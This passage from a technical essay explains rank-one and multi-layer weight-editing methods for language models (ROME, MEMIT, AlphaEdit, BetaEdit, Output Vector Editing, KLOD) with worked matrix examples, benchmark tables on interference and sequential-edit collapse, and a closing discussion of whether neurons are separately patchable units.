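Let the columns of K be those sample keys, and the columns of V the values that belong to them. The derivation assumes that training made W the best possible store for these pairs, meaning the matrix with the smallest squared error between WK and V. At that minimum,

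WKKᵀ = VKᵀ

The edited matrix should also have the smallest possible error, but only among matrices that satisfy Ŵk = v. The standard method for such constraints, Lagrange multipliers, adds one term:

ŴKKᵀ = VKᵀ + Lkᵀ

L is a column vector that the constraint will determine. Subtracting the first equation from the second removes V. With C written for KKᵀ, this leaves

(Ŵ − W)C = Lkᵀ

Multiplying both sides by C⁻¹, the inverse of C, gives the update:

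**Ŵ = W + L(C⁻¹k)ᵀ**

To find L, multiply this equation by k and set the result equal to v. Then Wk + L(kᵀC⁻¹k) = v. The expression in brackets is a single number, so

**L = (v − Wk) / (kᵀC⁻¹k)**

The numerator is the gap between the value the patcher wants and the value W returns now. Dividing by the denominator makes the edit exactly large enough to close that gap. The change is one column, L, multiplied by one row, (C⁻¹k)ᵀ, which is why it is called a rank-one edit.

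C is the uncentred covariance of the keys, computed without subtracting the average key. It measures how strongly each neuron responds to ordinary text and which neurons tend to respond together. Its inverse steers the edit away from directions in which ordinary keys are large.

For example, suppose two neurons respond independently, and the second typically has values twice as large as the first. C then has 1 and 4 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. For the key (1, 1), C⁻¹k is (1, ¼), so the edit changes the first neuron's column four times as much as the second's. Without C, the edit would change both columns equally and have a larger effect on ordinary text.

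The assumption that training made W an ideal store is doubtful, since nobody trains a layer on separate pairs of keys and values, but the formula doesn't depend on it. *Efficient Knowledge Editing via Minimal Precomputation* (Gupta, Lu and colleagues, 2025) describes the aim as keeping the matrix's existing outputs for the sample keys, whether or not those outputs were ideal. Combining that aim with the constraint Ŵk = v gives the same update.

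The patcher still has to estimate C. For ROME, Meng and colleagues used 100,000 keys from Wikipedia text, taken from all kinds of tokens, not just names. C is invertible only if the sample contains at least as many independent keys as there are numbers in a key (6,400 for GPT-2 XL). Gupta and colleagues report that a later method, MEMIT, originally used about 44 million keys per layer, which took 36 hours of computing for GPT-J. They recommend ten times the minimum number of keys, which is less than 0.4 per cent of the original amount and takes minutes to process. Using only the minimum made edits worse. They tested single edits and batches, but not sequential editing.

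### A two-by-two example

Let W and C both be the 2-by-2 identity matrix, with rows (1, 0) and (0, 1). The key is (1, 0), and W maps it to (1, 0). The patcher wants W to map it to (0, 1) instead.

1. C⁻¹ is also the identity, so C⁻¹k = (1, 0) and kᵀC⁻¹k = 1.
2. The gap is v − Wk = (0, 1) − (1, 0) = (−1, 1), so L = (−1, 1).
3. Multiplying L as a column by (1, 0) as a row gives a matrix with rows (−1, 0) and (1, 0).
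4. Adding this to W gives Ŵ, with rows (0, 0) and (1, 1).

We can check the edit by multiplying each row of Ŵ by the key. The first row gives 0 × 1 + 0 × 0 = 0 and the second gives 1 × 1 + 1 × 0 = 1, so Ŵ returns (0, 1) as intended. Ŵ still returns (0, 1) for the key (0, 1) because that key is at right angles to the edited one, but the output for a key at any other angle would change.

### How well ROME works

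Meng and colleagues tested ROME on false facts, which a model is unlikely to produce without a successful edit. They made 7,500 separate edits to GPT-2 XL, each taking about two seconds. The new answer became more probable than the old one for nearly every edited prompt and for 96.4 per cent of paraphrases. On prompts about similar subjects, the correct answer was more probable than the new one 75.4 per cent of the time, compared with 78.1 per cent before editing. Fine-tuning one layer's W₂ scored 87.9 per cent on paraphrases but reduced the score for similar subjects to 40.4 per cent.

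Some edits also had sensible consequences. After an edit that moved Liberty Island to Scotland, the model placed Loch Lomond nearby. But a ROME edit works in only one direction. Changing what follows "The capital of Kazakhstan is" does not change what follows "Astana is the capital of". Changing that as well requires a second edit with "Astana" as its subject.

The formula needs only a matrix with keys and values, so it isn't limited to transformers. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba* (2024) applies it to several matrices in Mamba, a language model with a different architecture.

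### MEMIT: many facts over several layers

ROME edits one fact at a time. *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues, 2022) reports that repeated ROME edits to GPT-J gave good results up to ten edits, but the results had begun to decline by 32. The paper's alternative, MEMIT, calculates thousands of edits together and spreads the changes across several layers.

Within one layer, MEMIT replaces ROME's strict requirement with a compromise. It minimises the total error over the old keys and the new ones, which gives the change

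Δ = RK₁ᵀ(C₀ + K₁K₁ᵀ)⁻¹

The columns of K₁ are the keys of the new facts, and the columns of R are the differences between the desired values and the current ones. C₀ is λ, a number the patcher chooses, times the average covariance of ordinary keys. A larger λ protects existing behaviour better but makes the new facts less likely to be stored. Meng and colleagues used λ = 15,000 for GPT-J.

In the small example, with C₀ equal to the identity and the same single edit, the matrix in brackets has 2 and 1 on its diagonal. The edited matrix then has rows (½, 0) and (½, 1), and returns (½, ½) for the key (1, 0). This is halfway between the old value and the new one, whereas ROME returns the new value exactly.

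In GPT-J, MEMIT edits layers 3 to 8:

1. For each fact, find a vector that would produce the new answer if it replaced the running vector after layer 8, at the last token of the subject.
2. At layer 3, measure the gap between that target and the actual running vector after layer 8. Edit W₂ to supply one sixth of it.
3. Run the model again, because the edit has changed what the later layers receive. Edit layer 4 to supply one fifth of the remaining gap.
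4. Continue with a quarter at layer 5, a third at layer 6, half at layer 7 and all that remains at layer 8.

If each layer supplied exactly its share, each would close a sixth of the original gap. Meng and colleagues spread the change across layers because smaller changes to each matrix tend to be more robust. In their tests, using more layers improved reliability, generalisation and locality.

The table compares methods on GPT-J after 10,000 false facts were written into it. The first two columns give the percentage of prompts for which the new answer was more probable than the old one, and the last gives the percentage of prompts about similar subjects for which the correct answer was still more probable.

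| | Edited prompts | Paraphrases | Similar subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edits | 15.2 | 17.7 | 83.5 |
| ROME, one fact after another | 50.2 | 50.4 | 50.2 |
| Fine-tuning | 99.4 | 77.0 | 46.9 |
| MEMIT | 98.9 | 88.6 | 73.7 |

ROME's scores are no better than chance. Fine-tuning worked less well than its scores suggest, because the tuned model could no longer write normal text. MEMIT kept the model fluent, though it lost about ten points on similar subjects. On a stricter test with 10,000 true facts, where the new answer had to be the model's top prediction, MEMIT succeeded on 96.7 per cent of the edited prompts and 89.7 per cent of paraphrases.

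Just after the American elections of November 2022, Meng and colleagues used MEMIT to add the winners to GPT-J. The edits worked on all the original prompts and 94 per cent of paraphrases. This is close to what someone patching an old model would want, although it covers only facts that can be stated as a subject, a relation and an answer.

### Output Vector Editing

Some methods change only a few neurons' columns of W₂. In *Neuron Patching*, Gu, Aleti and colleagues (2023) corrected errors in code-writing models by changing one or two neurons, and compared this to a software hotfix. In their example, a model used a nonexistent function, "manhattan", from a scientific library, and the patch made it use the real one, "cityblock".

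Hakimi, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *Output Vector Editing for Memorization Mitigation in Large Language Models*, use column edits to stop a model from reproducing passages of its training text. This differs from correcting a fact because there may be no clear subject and there is no replacement answer. Their method, Output Vector Editing, takes an opening that makes the model recite a known continuation and tries to break the recitation:

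1. Choose a word in the continuation where an edit should have a large effect for its size.
2. Find up to five layers whose feed-forward blocks most favour that word, and up to five neurons in each that contribute strongly.
3. Change those neurons' columns so that they push against the word instead of towards it.
4. Run the edited model, choose another word and repeat until the patcher has used up a fixed number of column updates.

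The third step also uses a least-squares formula. Let U be the matrix that converts a running vector into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and u the column of U for the unwanted token. To change that token's score by δ while disturbing the other scores as little as possible, the method adds

δ(UUᵀ)⁻¹u

to the neuron's column. This resembles ROME's formula, but the protection is different. C⁻¹ in ROME limits the effect on other inputs, while (UUᵀ)⁻¹ limits the effect on other output words. Nothing in this formula limits what happens when unrelated text activates the same neuron.

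The method usually can't change one score by the full amount, because OLMo-7B has about 50,000 scores and a column has only 4,096 numbers. If the method achieves a fraction c of the requested change, it multiplies the neuron's original push towards the word by 1 − 21c at the strength Hakimi and colleagues used. The push reverses only if c exceeds 1/21, about 0.048. In a simpler version that edited at a single word, all 28 passages with a typical value of c below 0.05 remained recoverable.

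They tested the full method on 634 passages that OLMo-7B could recite, restoring the original weights after each one. A passage counted as recovered if any of 21 attempts, using several ways of choosing words, came close to the original text. They also counted how many of the model's correct predictions became wrong on other texts that needed the same words.

| Method | Column updates per passage | Passages recovered | Correct predictions lost |
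|---|---|---|---|
| Output Vector Editing, up to 5 updates | 5 | 24.5% | 19.3% |
| Output Vector Editing, up to 20 updates | 19 | 2.1% | 53.3% |
| REVS, an earlier method | 376 | 32.0% | 4.1% |
| Setting the columns chosen by the 5-update version to zero | 5 | 71.9% | 4.7% |

Five updates did more to stop recitation than REVS did with 376, but they badly damaged other uses of the same words. Accuracy on general tests changed by less than 0.4 percentage points, so a patcher who relied on those tests would think the edit had almost no side effects.

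The advantage over REVS also disappeared on three other models, where REVS left fewer passages recoverable. On Llama 2 7B, for example, 14 per cent of passages remained recoverable after REVS and 58 per cent after five updates, although REVS did much more damage to that model's general performance. A small number of updates can still change the weights substantially. After editing for 100 passages in succession, Output Vector Editing had moved OLMo-7B's weights about four times as far in total distance as REVS had. Hakimi and colleagues claim only to reduce recitation under the conditions they tested, not to remove the underlying information.

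### Compared with overwriting instructions

Most of the effort in Microsoft's repair of Equation Editor went into making the correction fit. A weight edit always fits, because the new value has as many numbers as the old one and the edited matrix keeps its shape, so there is no need to add a jump or run displaced instructions elsewhere. The file stays the same size, and the model does the same calculations at the same speed.

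The change itself is much less confined, because ROME adds its column-times-row product to the entire matrix, as *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* (2025) describes. Each weight changes by one entry of L multiplied by one entry of C⁻¹k, so it stays the same only if one of those entries is zero. In GPT-2 XL, W₂ has 1,600 rows and 6,400 columns, so correcting one capital city can change all 10.24 million weights in the matrix. MEMIT can change about 400 million weights in GPT-J, roughly one in fifteen of the model's total. Output Vector Editing comes closer to overwriting an instruction, since each update changes only 4,096 numbers in one neuron's column. However, every input that activates that neuron will use the new column.

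Microsoft's patcher could also overwrite a redundant jump. A matrix has no such spare space when C has an inverse, as ROME requires. The sample keys then span every direction, so any change to the matrix alters the value it returns for at least one of them. Null-space editing therefore makes its changes in directions that ordinary keys hardly use, so the values returned for those keys should change only slightly.

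## How an edit disturbs unrelated behaviour

An edited weight matrix acts on every token of every prompt, whereas a patched instruction in an executable acts only when execution reaches it. An edit aimed at "Kazakhstan" changes the value for another key only to the extent that the other key overlaps with the key for "Kazakhstan". Researchers call this unwanted change interference, and its size follows from ROME's rank-one formula.

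### More features than dimensions

Keys overlap because of superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions. Hu and colleagues illustrate this with three neurons, which form a three-dimensional space with room for only three directions at right angles to each other. If the network represents six features in that space, some of their directions must overlap, so reading one feature also picks up a little of the others.

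Random directions overlap very little when there are thousands of neurons. On a scale where 0 means two directions are at right angles and 1 means they are the same, two random directions among GPT-2 XL's 6,400-number keys typically overlap by about 1/80. A network can therefore represent far more than 6,400 features that hardly disturb one another. The remaining overlap does little harm in normal use, but it causes every edit to one feature to affect others as well.

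### How far one edit reaches

Suppose a patcher edits the value for key kᵢ, and kⱼ is the key for some unrelated fact. ROME adds L(C⁻¹kᵢ)ᵀ to the matrix, so the value for kⱼ changes by

L(C⁻¹kᵢ)ᵀkⱼ = L(kᵢᵀC⁻¹kⱼ)

L is the intended change, v − Wkᵢ, divided by the number kᵢᵀC⁻¹kᵢ. Putting that in gives

**change in the value for kⱼ = p(i, j) × (v − Wkᵢ)**

where

**p(i, j) = (kᵢᵀC⁻¹kⱼ) / (kᵢᵀC⁻¹kᵢ)**

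The unrelated value changes by p times the change in the edited value. If p is 0, it does not change. If p is 1, it changes by the same amount as the edited value, and if p is negative, it moves in the opposite direction.

The two-by-two example shows this. W and C were both the identity, and the edit changed the value for the key (1, 0) from (1, 0) to (0, 1), an intended change of (−1, 1). The unrelated key (0.6, 0.8) has a p of 0.6 × 1 + 0.8 × 0 = 0.6, so its value shifts by 0.6 × (−1, 1) = (−0.6, 0.6), from (0.6, 0.8) to (0, 1.4). The key (0, 1) has a p of 0, so its value stays the same.

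C changes how much an edit disturbs each key. In the earlier example where C has 1 and 4 on its diagonal, including C in the formula for an edit to (1, 1) lowers p from 1 to 0.4 for the key (0, 2), but raises it from 0.5 to 0.8 for the key (1, 0). ROME thus shifts interference from directions that ordinary text uses heavily to directions that it uses less.

A subject's p with itself is always 1. ROME's key represents "Kazakhstan" rather than "the capital of Kazakhstan", so an edit to the capital also applies almost in full to a question about the country's currency. The method relies on finding a value that changes the answer about the capital without changing other answers about Kazakhstan, and p doesn't help find that value.

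### Overlap between real facts

Hu and colleagues measured the overlap, p, between 128 facts in every layer of eleven models, from GPT-2 Small to Llama 3.1 8B. They found some overlap in every layer of every model. Most values were very close to zero but a few were much larger, so a typical edit barely affects most other facts and strongly affects a few.

Vladimir Mayakovsky and Vladimir Bukovsky, both native speakers of Russian, were one of the worst affected pairs. Their p was 1.00 in GPT-J's first layer, so an edit there that changed Mayakovsky's native language to French would also change Bukovsky's. Windows 8.1 and Mac OS X 10.1 also had a p of 1.00, although different companies make them.

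Hu and colleagues suggest that the facts in such pairs are closely related, but a simpler explanation is that the names end in the same token. Mayakovsky and Bukovsky both end in "ovsky", and the two operating systems both end in ".1". The key comes from the last token of the name, and GPT-J's first feed-forward block receives only that token, because it runs alongside the first attention block instead of after it. Two names that end in the same token therefore have identical keys in that layer. Weaker pairs also fit the pattern, such as Windows 2000 and the Honda S2000, at 0.13. Patchers usually edit GPT-J from layer 3 onwards, where attention has already brought in the rest of the name. Keys still overlap in those layers, but between other facts.

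Larger models seem to keep facts further apart. The lowest of the twenty highest values in GPT-2 Small's first layer was 0.61. In GPT-J, fourteen of the twenty were 1.00 and the next was only 0.13. Hu and colleagues found a similar trend within three families of models using kurtosis, a statistic that is high when most values are close to the average and a few are far from it. But a handful of pairs at exactly 1.00 would also raise the kurtosis, so a high figure doesn't guarantee that an edit is safe.

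The coefficient is also a limited guide to damage because it measures only the change in one matrix's output, and a small change there usually leaves the model's final answer the same. An edit leaves the matrix's output unchanged for every other key only if p is 0 for all of them, but a patcher can often accept small nonzero values.

### AlphaEdit: keeping out of occupied directions

ROME and MEMIT weigh the disturbance to ordinary keys against other aims. Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *AlphaEdit*, try to rule it out instead. If Δ is the change to the matrix and K₀ holds the keys to protect, they want ΔK₀ to be zero, so that every protected key gets exactly the value it had before. The method works as follows:

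1. Collect keys for 100,000 facts from Wikipedia. These are the protected keys.
2. Compute K₀K₀ᵀ and split the space into directions at right angles to each other, each with a number (its eigenvalue) that measures how strongly the protected keys use it.
3. Discard every direction whose number is above 0.01.
4. Build a projection matrix P, which keeps the part of a vector that lies in the remaining directions and removes the rest.
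5. Calculate the edit so that the change has the form ΔP. An extra term limits the disturbance to facts that the patcher has already edited.

P doesn't depend on the new facts, so the patcher computes it only once. Fang and colleagues say that adding P to existing methods takes a single line of code.

In the small example, suppose the patcher wants to protect (0.6, 0.8). The only direction at right angles to it is (0.8, −0.6). The part of (1, 0) in this direction is (0.64, −0.48). Scaling it up so that the edit still has its full effect on (1, 0) gives a row factor of (1, −0.75), where ROME used (1, 0). The column factor is still (−1, 1), so the edited matrix has rows (0, 0.75) and (1, 0.25).

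This matrix returns (0, 1) for the edited key, as intended, and (0.6, 0.8) for the protected key, as before. But protecting that key shifts the value for the key (0, 1), which ROME's edit left unchanged, by (0.75, −0.75).

The row factor has also grown, from a length of 1 to 1.25. The more a protected key overlaps with the edited one, the longer the row factor has to be, and the more it disturbs any unprotected key it overlaps with. AlphaEdit limits this by penalising large changes, but the penalty also weakens the edit. At the standard penalty strength, the value for (1, 0) in this example would move only 39 per cent of the way to its target. *On the Geometric Bottlenecks of Cross-Lingual Knowledge Editing* (2026) describes the same effect in real models, where projection can weaken an edit whose key lies largely in the occupied directions.

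Real models give an edit many more directions to use. Protecting one key leaves only one direction in two dimensions, but 6,399 in GPT-2 XL. If the protected key overlaps with the edited one by 1/80, which is typical of a random key, the row factor grows by less than a hundredth of one per cent. The edit can therefore avoid many protected keys without affecting other keys much more strongly.

The method still needs its cutoff, because so large a sample of keys leaves no direction completely unused. It treats a direction below 0.01 as empty even though some protected keys use it, so the guarantee is only approximate. The guarantee also applies only to the sampled keys. *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"* (2026) points out that the theory covers a fixed snapshot of protected keys and doesn't establish what happens over many rounds of editing or in other architectures.

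Fang and colleagues' own results were still a clear advance. After 2,000 edits to Llama 3 8B, AlphaEdit scored 98.9 per cent on the edited prompts and 94.2 per cent on paraphrases, while MEMIT scored about 65 per cent on both. On prompts about similar subjects, AlphaEdit scored 67.9 per cent and MEMIT 51.6. The unedited model scored 89.5 on those prompts, so even the model edited with AlphaEdit lost more than 20 points on facts the method was supposed to leave alone.

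### A thousand small changes

When a patcher makes many edits in turn, an unrelated key collects interference from all of them. After n edits, its value has moved by

p(1, j)δ₁ + p(2, j)δ₂ + … + p(n, j)δₙ

where δᵢ is the intended change of the i-th edit. Suppose there are 1,000 edits, each with a p of 0.01 and an intended change of the same size. If all the changes point the same way, they add up to 1,000 × 0.01 = 10 times one edit's full change, which would almost certainly destroy the fact. If they point in random directions, they mostly cancel. The typical total is then √1,000 × 0.01, or about 0.3 times one edit's change.

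Hu and colleagues write that interference grows linearly, which corresponds to the aligned case, but their measured values of p centre on zero, so much of the interference probably cancels. The edits are not independent, though, because ROME calculates each δᵢ from the matrix as earlier edits left it, and damage to a key can make the next edit larger. When Hu and colleagues kept applying ROME to GPT-J, the model's confidence in unrelated facts fell until it lost them. Later edits also disturb earlier ones, and the first edit in a series is exposed to all the rest.

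AlphaEdit did not prevent this build-up in a test on Llama 3 8B, even for the keys it is meant to protect. *BetaEdit* (Liu, Liu and Li, 2026) measured how far the values for those keys moved over 2,000 edits. The movement grew steadily and was often larger than with MEMIT. Each edit changes the values slightly through directions that the cutoff wrongly treats as empty, and these changes add up.

BetaEdit revises AlphaEdit in two ways. It restores the penalty for disturbing protected keys, which AlphaEdit had dropped as unnecessary. It also adds the keys of earlier edits to the protected set and recomputes P every 1,000 edits. The table shows the percentage of edited prompts for which the new answer was the model's top prediction, after edits made one at a time to Llama 3 8B. CounterFact is a set of false facts, and ZsRE is a set of short questions.

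| | CounterFact, 5,000 edits | CounterFact, 10,000 edits | ZsRE, 5,000 edits | ZsRE, 10,000 edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MEMIT, adjusted to protect earlier edits | 87.1 | 0 | 97.0 | 93.2 |
| AlphaEdit | 0 | 0 | 84.2 | 0 |
| BetaEdit | 89.0 | 73.2 | 97.4 | 96.6 |

BetaEdit lasts longest, but its score on unrelated facts in CounterFact fell from 21.8 to 10.2 per cent over the 10,000 edits.

MEMIT outlasted AlphaEdit here once it also took earlier edits into account. The order was reversed on GPT-J, where after 10,000 edits AlphaEdit still succeeded on 82.6 per cent of CounterFact edits and MEMIT on 27.2 per cent. Still, the first result suggests that the projection may not provide most of the protection. *FisherEdit* (2026) raises the same doubt and tries to separate the effect of the projection from those of the penalty and the cutoff.

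In another of Liu and colleagues' tests on Llama 3 8B, after 2,000 edits, 95.6 per cent still held when earlier edits were protected, and none held without that protection. They argue that a new edit which avoids the directions of earlier ones adds no further change along them, so the matrix changes less overall. They prove this assuming that no two edits pull against each other.

The protection also depends on the edits having different keys. When Liu and colleagues placed each edit at the last token of the prompt instead of the last token of the subject, success fell to 54.7 per cent after 300 edits, and the model was useless by 2,000. Many prompts end in a word such as "is", so their keys are nearly the same and p is close to 1. Several edits to one subject would have the same problem.

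### Weak directions

The interference coefficient describes one matrix's output. In *Revisiting Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models*, Ren, Song and colleagues (2026) ask how much a change in that output matters to later activations. They argue that a small edit can cause a change that is very large relative to the model's normal activity in some directions.

They recorded a layer's activations for 100,000 pieces of text and ranked the directions of variation from strongest to weakest. In layer 30 of Llama 3.1 8B, the strongest direction was more than 100 million times as strong as the weakest. They then divided an edit's change along each direction by the usual size of the variation in that direction. A shift of 0.001 would be negligible along the strongest direction but about 8,000 times the usual size along the weakest.

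The argument rests on three assumptions:

- The activations really are this uneven. Ren and colleagues call this dimensional collapse, and their measurements support it in every model they examined.
- A single edit is small enough for a linear approximation of its effects to be useful. This held in most layers of ordinary language models, but less well in T5, an older model with a different design.
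- The directions stay roughly fixed over a short series of edits. This is the shakiest assumption, because the weak directions moved almost at once. Ren and colleagues treat it as an idealisation.

If edits all push the same way, the relative change in a weak direction grows in proportion to the number of edits. Ren and colleagues expect the real damage to be worse because the directions also shift.

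The mathematics is sound but only loosely linked to behaviour. A direction that a model barely uses may not matter, however much an edit changes it, and Ren and colleagues state that they don't assume weak directions carry meaning. In their measurements, a single AlphaEdit edit changed 4,095 of layer 30's 4,096 directions by more than their usual size, yet one edit doesn't ruin a model. The average relative change in that layer was 217 and the largest was about 886,000. Since 886,000 divided by 4,096 is about 216, one direction accounts for almost the whole average, and the rest changed by only a little more than their usual size.

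Ren and colleagues also found that as ROME and MEMIT edits accumulated, larger distortions went with lower scores for reliability, locality and portability, with correlations between −0.73 and −0.96. But distortion and damage both increase with the number of edits, so they would correlate even if neither caused the other. AlphaEdit showed no significant correlation.

The movement of the strong directions is more persuasive evidence. On a scale where 1 means unchanged, the ten strongest directions in layer 30 scored 0.973 after 1,000 AlphaEdit edits. They scored 0.274 after only 20 ROME edits, which is also when ROME starts to fail.

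### How eleven methods held up

Ren and colleagues tested editing on four models with seven or eight billion weights (Llama 2, Llama 3.1, Mistral and a reasoning model from DeepSeek) and on two larger ones, Llama 2 13B and Qwen3 14B. Of the eleven methods, seven change existing weights:

- ROME, MEMIT and AlphaEdit
- PMET and RECT, two variants of the same approach
- FT-L, a restricted form of fine-tuning
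- MEND, which trains a second network to predict the changes

AdaLoRA and WISE add new weights. GRACE and SCR keep the new facts outside the model's weights.

The models had to write out their answers unaided, a harder test than many earlier studies used. Another language model judged whether each answer matched the expected one, and it agreed with human judges in 96 per cent of 250 sampled cases.

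The table gives the reliability of four methods on Llama 3.1 8B, as a percentage, as the number of successive ZsRE edits rises.

| Edits | AlphaEdit | MEMIT | ROME | MEND |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 83 | 79 | 80 | 18 |
| 10 | 83 | 74 | 73 | 0 |
| 20 | 83 | 73 | 43 | 0 |
| 50 | 83 | 75 | 2 | 0 |
| 500 | 80 | 71 | 2 | 0 |
| 1,000 | 74 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Full dataset | 69 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

ROME is usable for about ten edits but not for fifty, and MEND fails within ten. Using a larger model didn't help. On Qwen3 14B, ROME's reliability was 68 per cent for single edits and 0.08 per cent after the full series. MEMIT's failure is the hardest to anticipate, because the model appears to work well at 500 edits but has collapsed completely by 1,000. It is therefore safer to test unrelated questions throughout a series of edits and keep copies of earlier versions, since a good result at one point is weak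 evidence about the next few hundred edits.

AlphaEdit is the only one of the four still working at the end, but its other scores are much weaker. These are the results for the full dataset, with the unedited model for comparison. SCR is a retrieval method that looks up the new facts as text and adds them to the prompt.

| | Reliability | Generalisation | Locality | Portability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
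| Unedited model | 2.70 | 2.40 | 14.26 | 3.68 |
| ROME | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| MEND | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| AlphaEdit | 69.49 | 55.50 | 8.38 | 8.58 |
| SCR | 84.40 | 75.56 | 16.03 | 46.41 |

The model scores 8.38 on locality after editing with AlphaEdit, but it scored only 14.26 before. The unedited model would have scored 100 if locality measured agreement with its own earlier answers. The judge apparently compared the answers with correct reference answers instead, and the unedited model got most of the questions wrong. On that reading, the model answered about 40 per cent fewer unrelated questions correctly after the edit.

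That is still a serious loss, and other tests showed worse ones. On a set of false facts about well-known subjects, AlphaEdit reduced locality from 30.19 to 1.33. On a set of news-like events, which Ren and colleagues broke down into separate facts for editing, it reduced locality from 56.73 to 19.96. They also compared answers to unrelated questions word for word with the unedited model's. After a full series of AlphaEdit edits, only 1.3 per cent were identical. This measure is very strict because it counts harmless rewording as a change, but SCR left 46 per cent identical on the same test.

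AlphaEdit raised portability from a baseline of 3.68 to 8.58, so the edits had some of the right consequences, but very few. In the Kazakhstan example, the edited model would usually say "Astana" when asked for the capital but would usually fail the question about the Baikonur spaceport.

AlphaEdit's results depend heavily on the model, so settings that work on one may not work on another. On Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B, it scored close to zero after sequential editing at both penalty strengths Ren and colleagues tried. On Llama 3.1, raising the penalty from 1 to 10 lifted reliability on ZsRE from 37 to 67 per cent.

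### Models that reason before answering

The DeepSeek model, which writes out a chain of reasoning before it answers, was harder to edit. After sequential editing with AlphaEdit, reliability was 46 per cent and portability was 7.62. Locality was 8.00, down from 15.50 in the unedited model. ROME's reliability was 36 per cent on single edits and 1 per cent on sequential edits.

One edit was meant to make the model name Dagobert as the father of Eteocles, a figure from Greek myth. In the transcript, the model began its reasoning with "Dagobert?", then discussed the kings of the Franks and settled on Clovis I. The edit produced the intended first word, but the reasoning that followed overrode it. The discussion of Frankish kings also looks like a side effect of the edit, since Dagobert was a Frankish king and Eteocles has no connection to the Franks.

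Damage to the reasoning itself varied enormously. The table gives average accuracy on five mathematics tests, where the unedited model scored 53.5 per cent.

| | After 10 edits | After 100 edits |
|---|---|---|
| ROME | 50.7 | 0 |
| RECT | 45.1 | 0.03 |
| MEND | 0 | 0 |
| AlphaEdit | 53.9 | 53.1 |

AlphaEdit did almost no harm here, and on three broader tests it lost less than two points. These results are hard to reconcile with Ren and colleagues' conclusion that weight edits "consistently" degrade a model's core abilities. Their evidence supports the narrower conclusion that most methods destroy the model after enough edits, but the best one can leave general ability intact for at least 100 edits while still disturbing particular facts.

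### The stronger showing of retrieval

SCR beat every weight-editing method in nearly all of these tests, by the widest margin on portability. A model that has the new fact in its prompt can reason from it, whereas an edited model often just produces the new answer. But SCR was slower to answer questions, taking about 1.75 seconds with 1,000 stored facts, compared with 0.83 seconds for the AlphaEdit model. AlphaEdit needed about 14 seconds to make each edit, and SCR needed almost no time.

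Ren and colleagues also gave edited models the same retrieved text as the unedited model. Over the full dataset, the model edited with AlphaEdit scored 26.8 on portability, while the unedited model scored 46.4. The edits had apparently made the model worse at using information in its prompt. Models that MEMIT, ROME or MEND had already broken scored zero even when the prompt contained the answer.

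Ren and colleagues call their theory a hypothesis that further tests could refute. They write that their findings "should not be considered a wholesale rejection" of weight editing, and that it may still work under careful constraints or with better regularisation.

A newer paper, *KLOD* (Jeong, Kim and Kang, 2026), supports that caution. It returns to fine-tuning but changes what the training rewards. Ordinary fine-tuning keeps raising the new answer's probability towards 1 and doesn't control what happens to the alternatives. KLOD stops raising it at 0.85 and penalises changes in the relative probabilities of all the other words. It trains a single matrix on all the facts together, over several passes, so there are no later edits to overwrite earlier ones.

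After 3,000 CounterFact edits to Llama 3 8B, the model gave the new answer 99.7 per cent of the time, and its average on five general tests fell only from 62.1 to 60.8. Locality, the share of predictions on unrelated prompts that matched the unedited model's, was 44.8 per cent, compared with 15.8 for AlphaEdit and below 2 for the best earlier fine-tuning methods. But generalisation fell to 47.4 per cent, about ten points below those fine-tuning methods. More than half of the unrelated predictions had changed, even though these figures come from a more lenient test than Ren and colleagues used. The same method disturbed unrelated predictions much less on ZsRE, where 86.5 per cent stayed the same.

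## Whether a network has parts that can be patched separately

Several tools that check binary patches compare programs one function at a time. This works because other code normally enters a function through a call, supplies inputs in agreed places and collects a result, so a patcher who preserves that interface can rewrite everything inside. Microsoft's patcher did change a function's interface in Equation Editor, but had only two callers to correct.

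A weight matrix has no obvious boundaries of this kind, and an edit aimed at one fact can disturb others. The network might still contain smaller parts that can be changed separately. A part counts as separate only if changing or removing it has little measured effect on everything else the model does. A clear description of what the part does is helpful but isn't enough.

### Neurons with one main job

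Neurons are the most obvious candidates because the file stores each one's weights separately, as a row of W₁ and a column of W₂. Setting the column to zero removes the neuron's effect.

Until recently, many interpretability researchers thought neurons were the wrong unit to study. Anthropic (2023) described many neurons as polysemantic, meaning that each responds to several seemingly unrelated inputs. For example, one neuron in the image model Inception v1 responds to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. Removing it to fix a mistake about cats might also affect how the model handles cars. The usual explanation was superposition, and researchers turned to tools such as sparse autoencoders, which are separate networks that rewrite a layer's activations as a longer list of features, only a few of which are active at a time.

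In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, argued that the field had misread its evidence, some of which he had helped produce. In 2019 he and Olah found a car feature that seemed to be spread across a set of unrelated dog neurons, and this became a standard example of superposition. Cammarata now thinks it was not superposition, because no later neuron reads the car back out of that combination.

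Each neuron has two poles, one for positive activation and one for negative. In the essay, Cammarata estimates from preliminary checks of Qwen3-32B, an open language model, that about 90 per cent of poles have one main job, about 7 per cent have two related jobs, and 2 to 4 per cent remain unexplained. In 2023, a project that Cammarata started at OpenAI found only about 1.7 per cent of neurons interpretable, even by its most generous measure.

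Counting poles suits someone who wants to understand the network, but it makes the neuron look like a better unit for patching than it is. Both poles use the same column of W₂, which a positive activation adds to the running vector and a negative one subtracts. Rewriting the column to change one pole therefore changes the other as well.

The estimate also depends on what counts as one job, as Cammarata acknowledges. One neuron responds strongly to the Titanic and weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. Another detected the letters "iy", then during training came to detect "diy" and eventually "do it yourself". Cammarata regards such additions as natural extensions of a single job, which seems fair. But an edit to the neuron's column would affect all of them.

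### How many neurons a token needs

Colleagues of Cammarata followed the essay with a technical paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026). It studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, which divides its feed-forward blocks into many smaller ones, called experts, and runs only a few of them for each token. The paper reports that most neurons have one role, or one that matters far more than the rest. Given short written descriptions of the neurons, another model could distinguish passages that activate a neuron from random text with 95 per cent accuracy. There were exceptions, such as a neuron for Colorado with a rare second role involving tornadoes.

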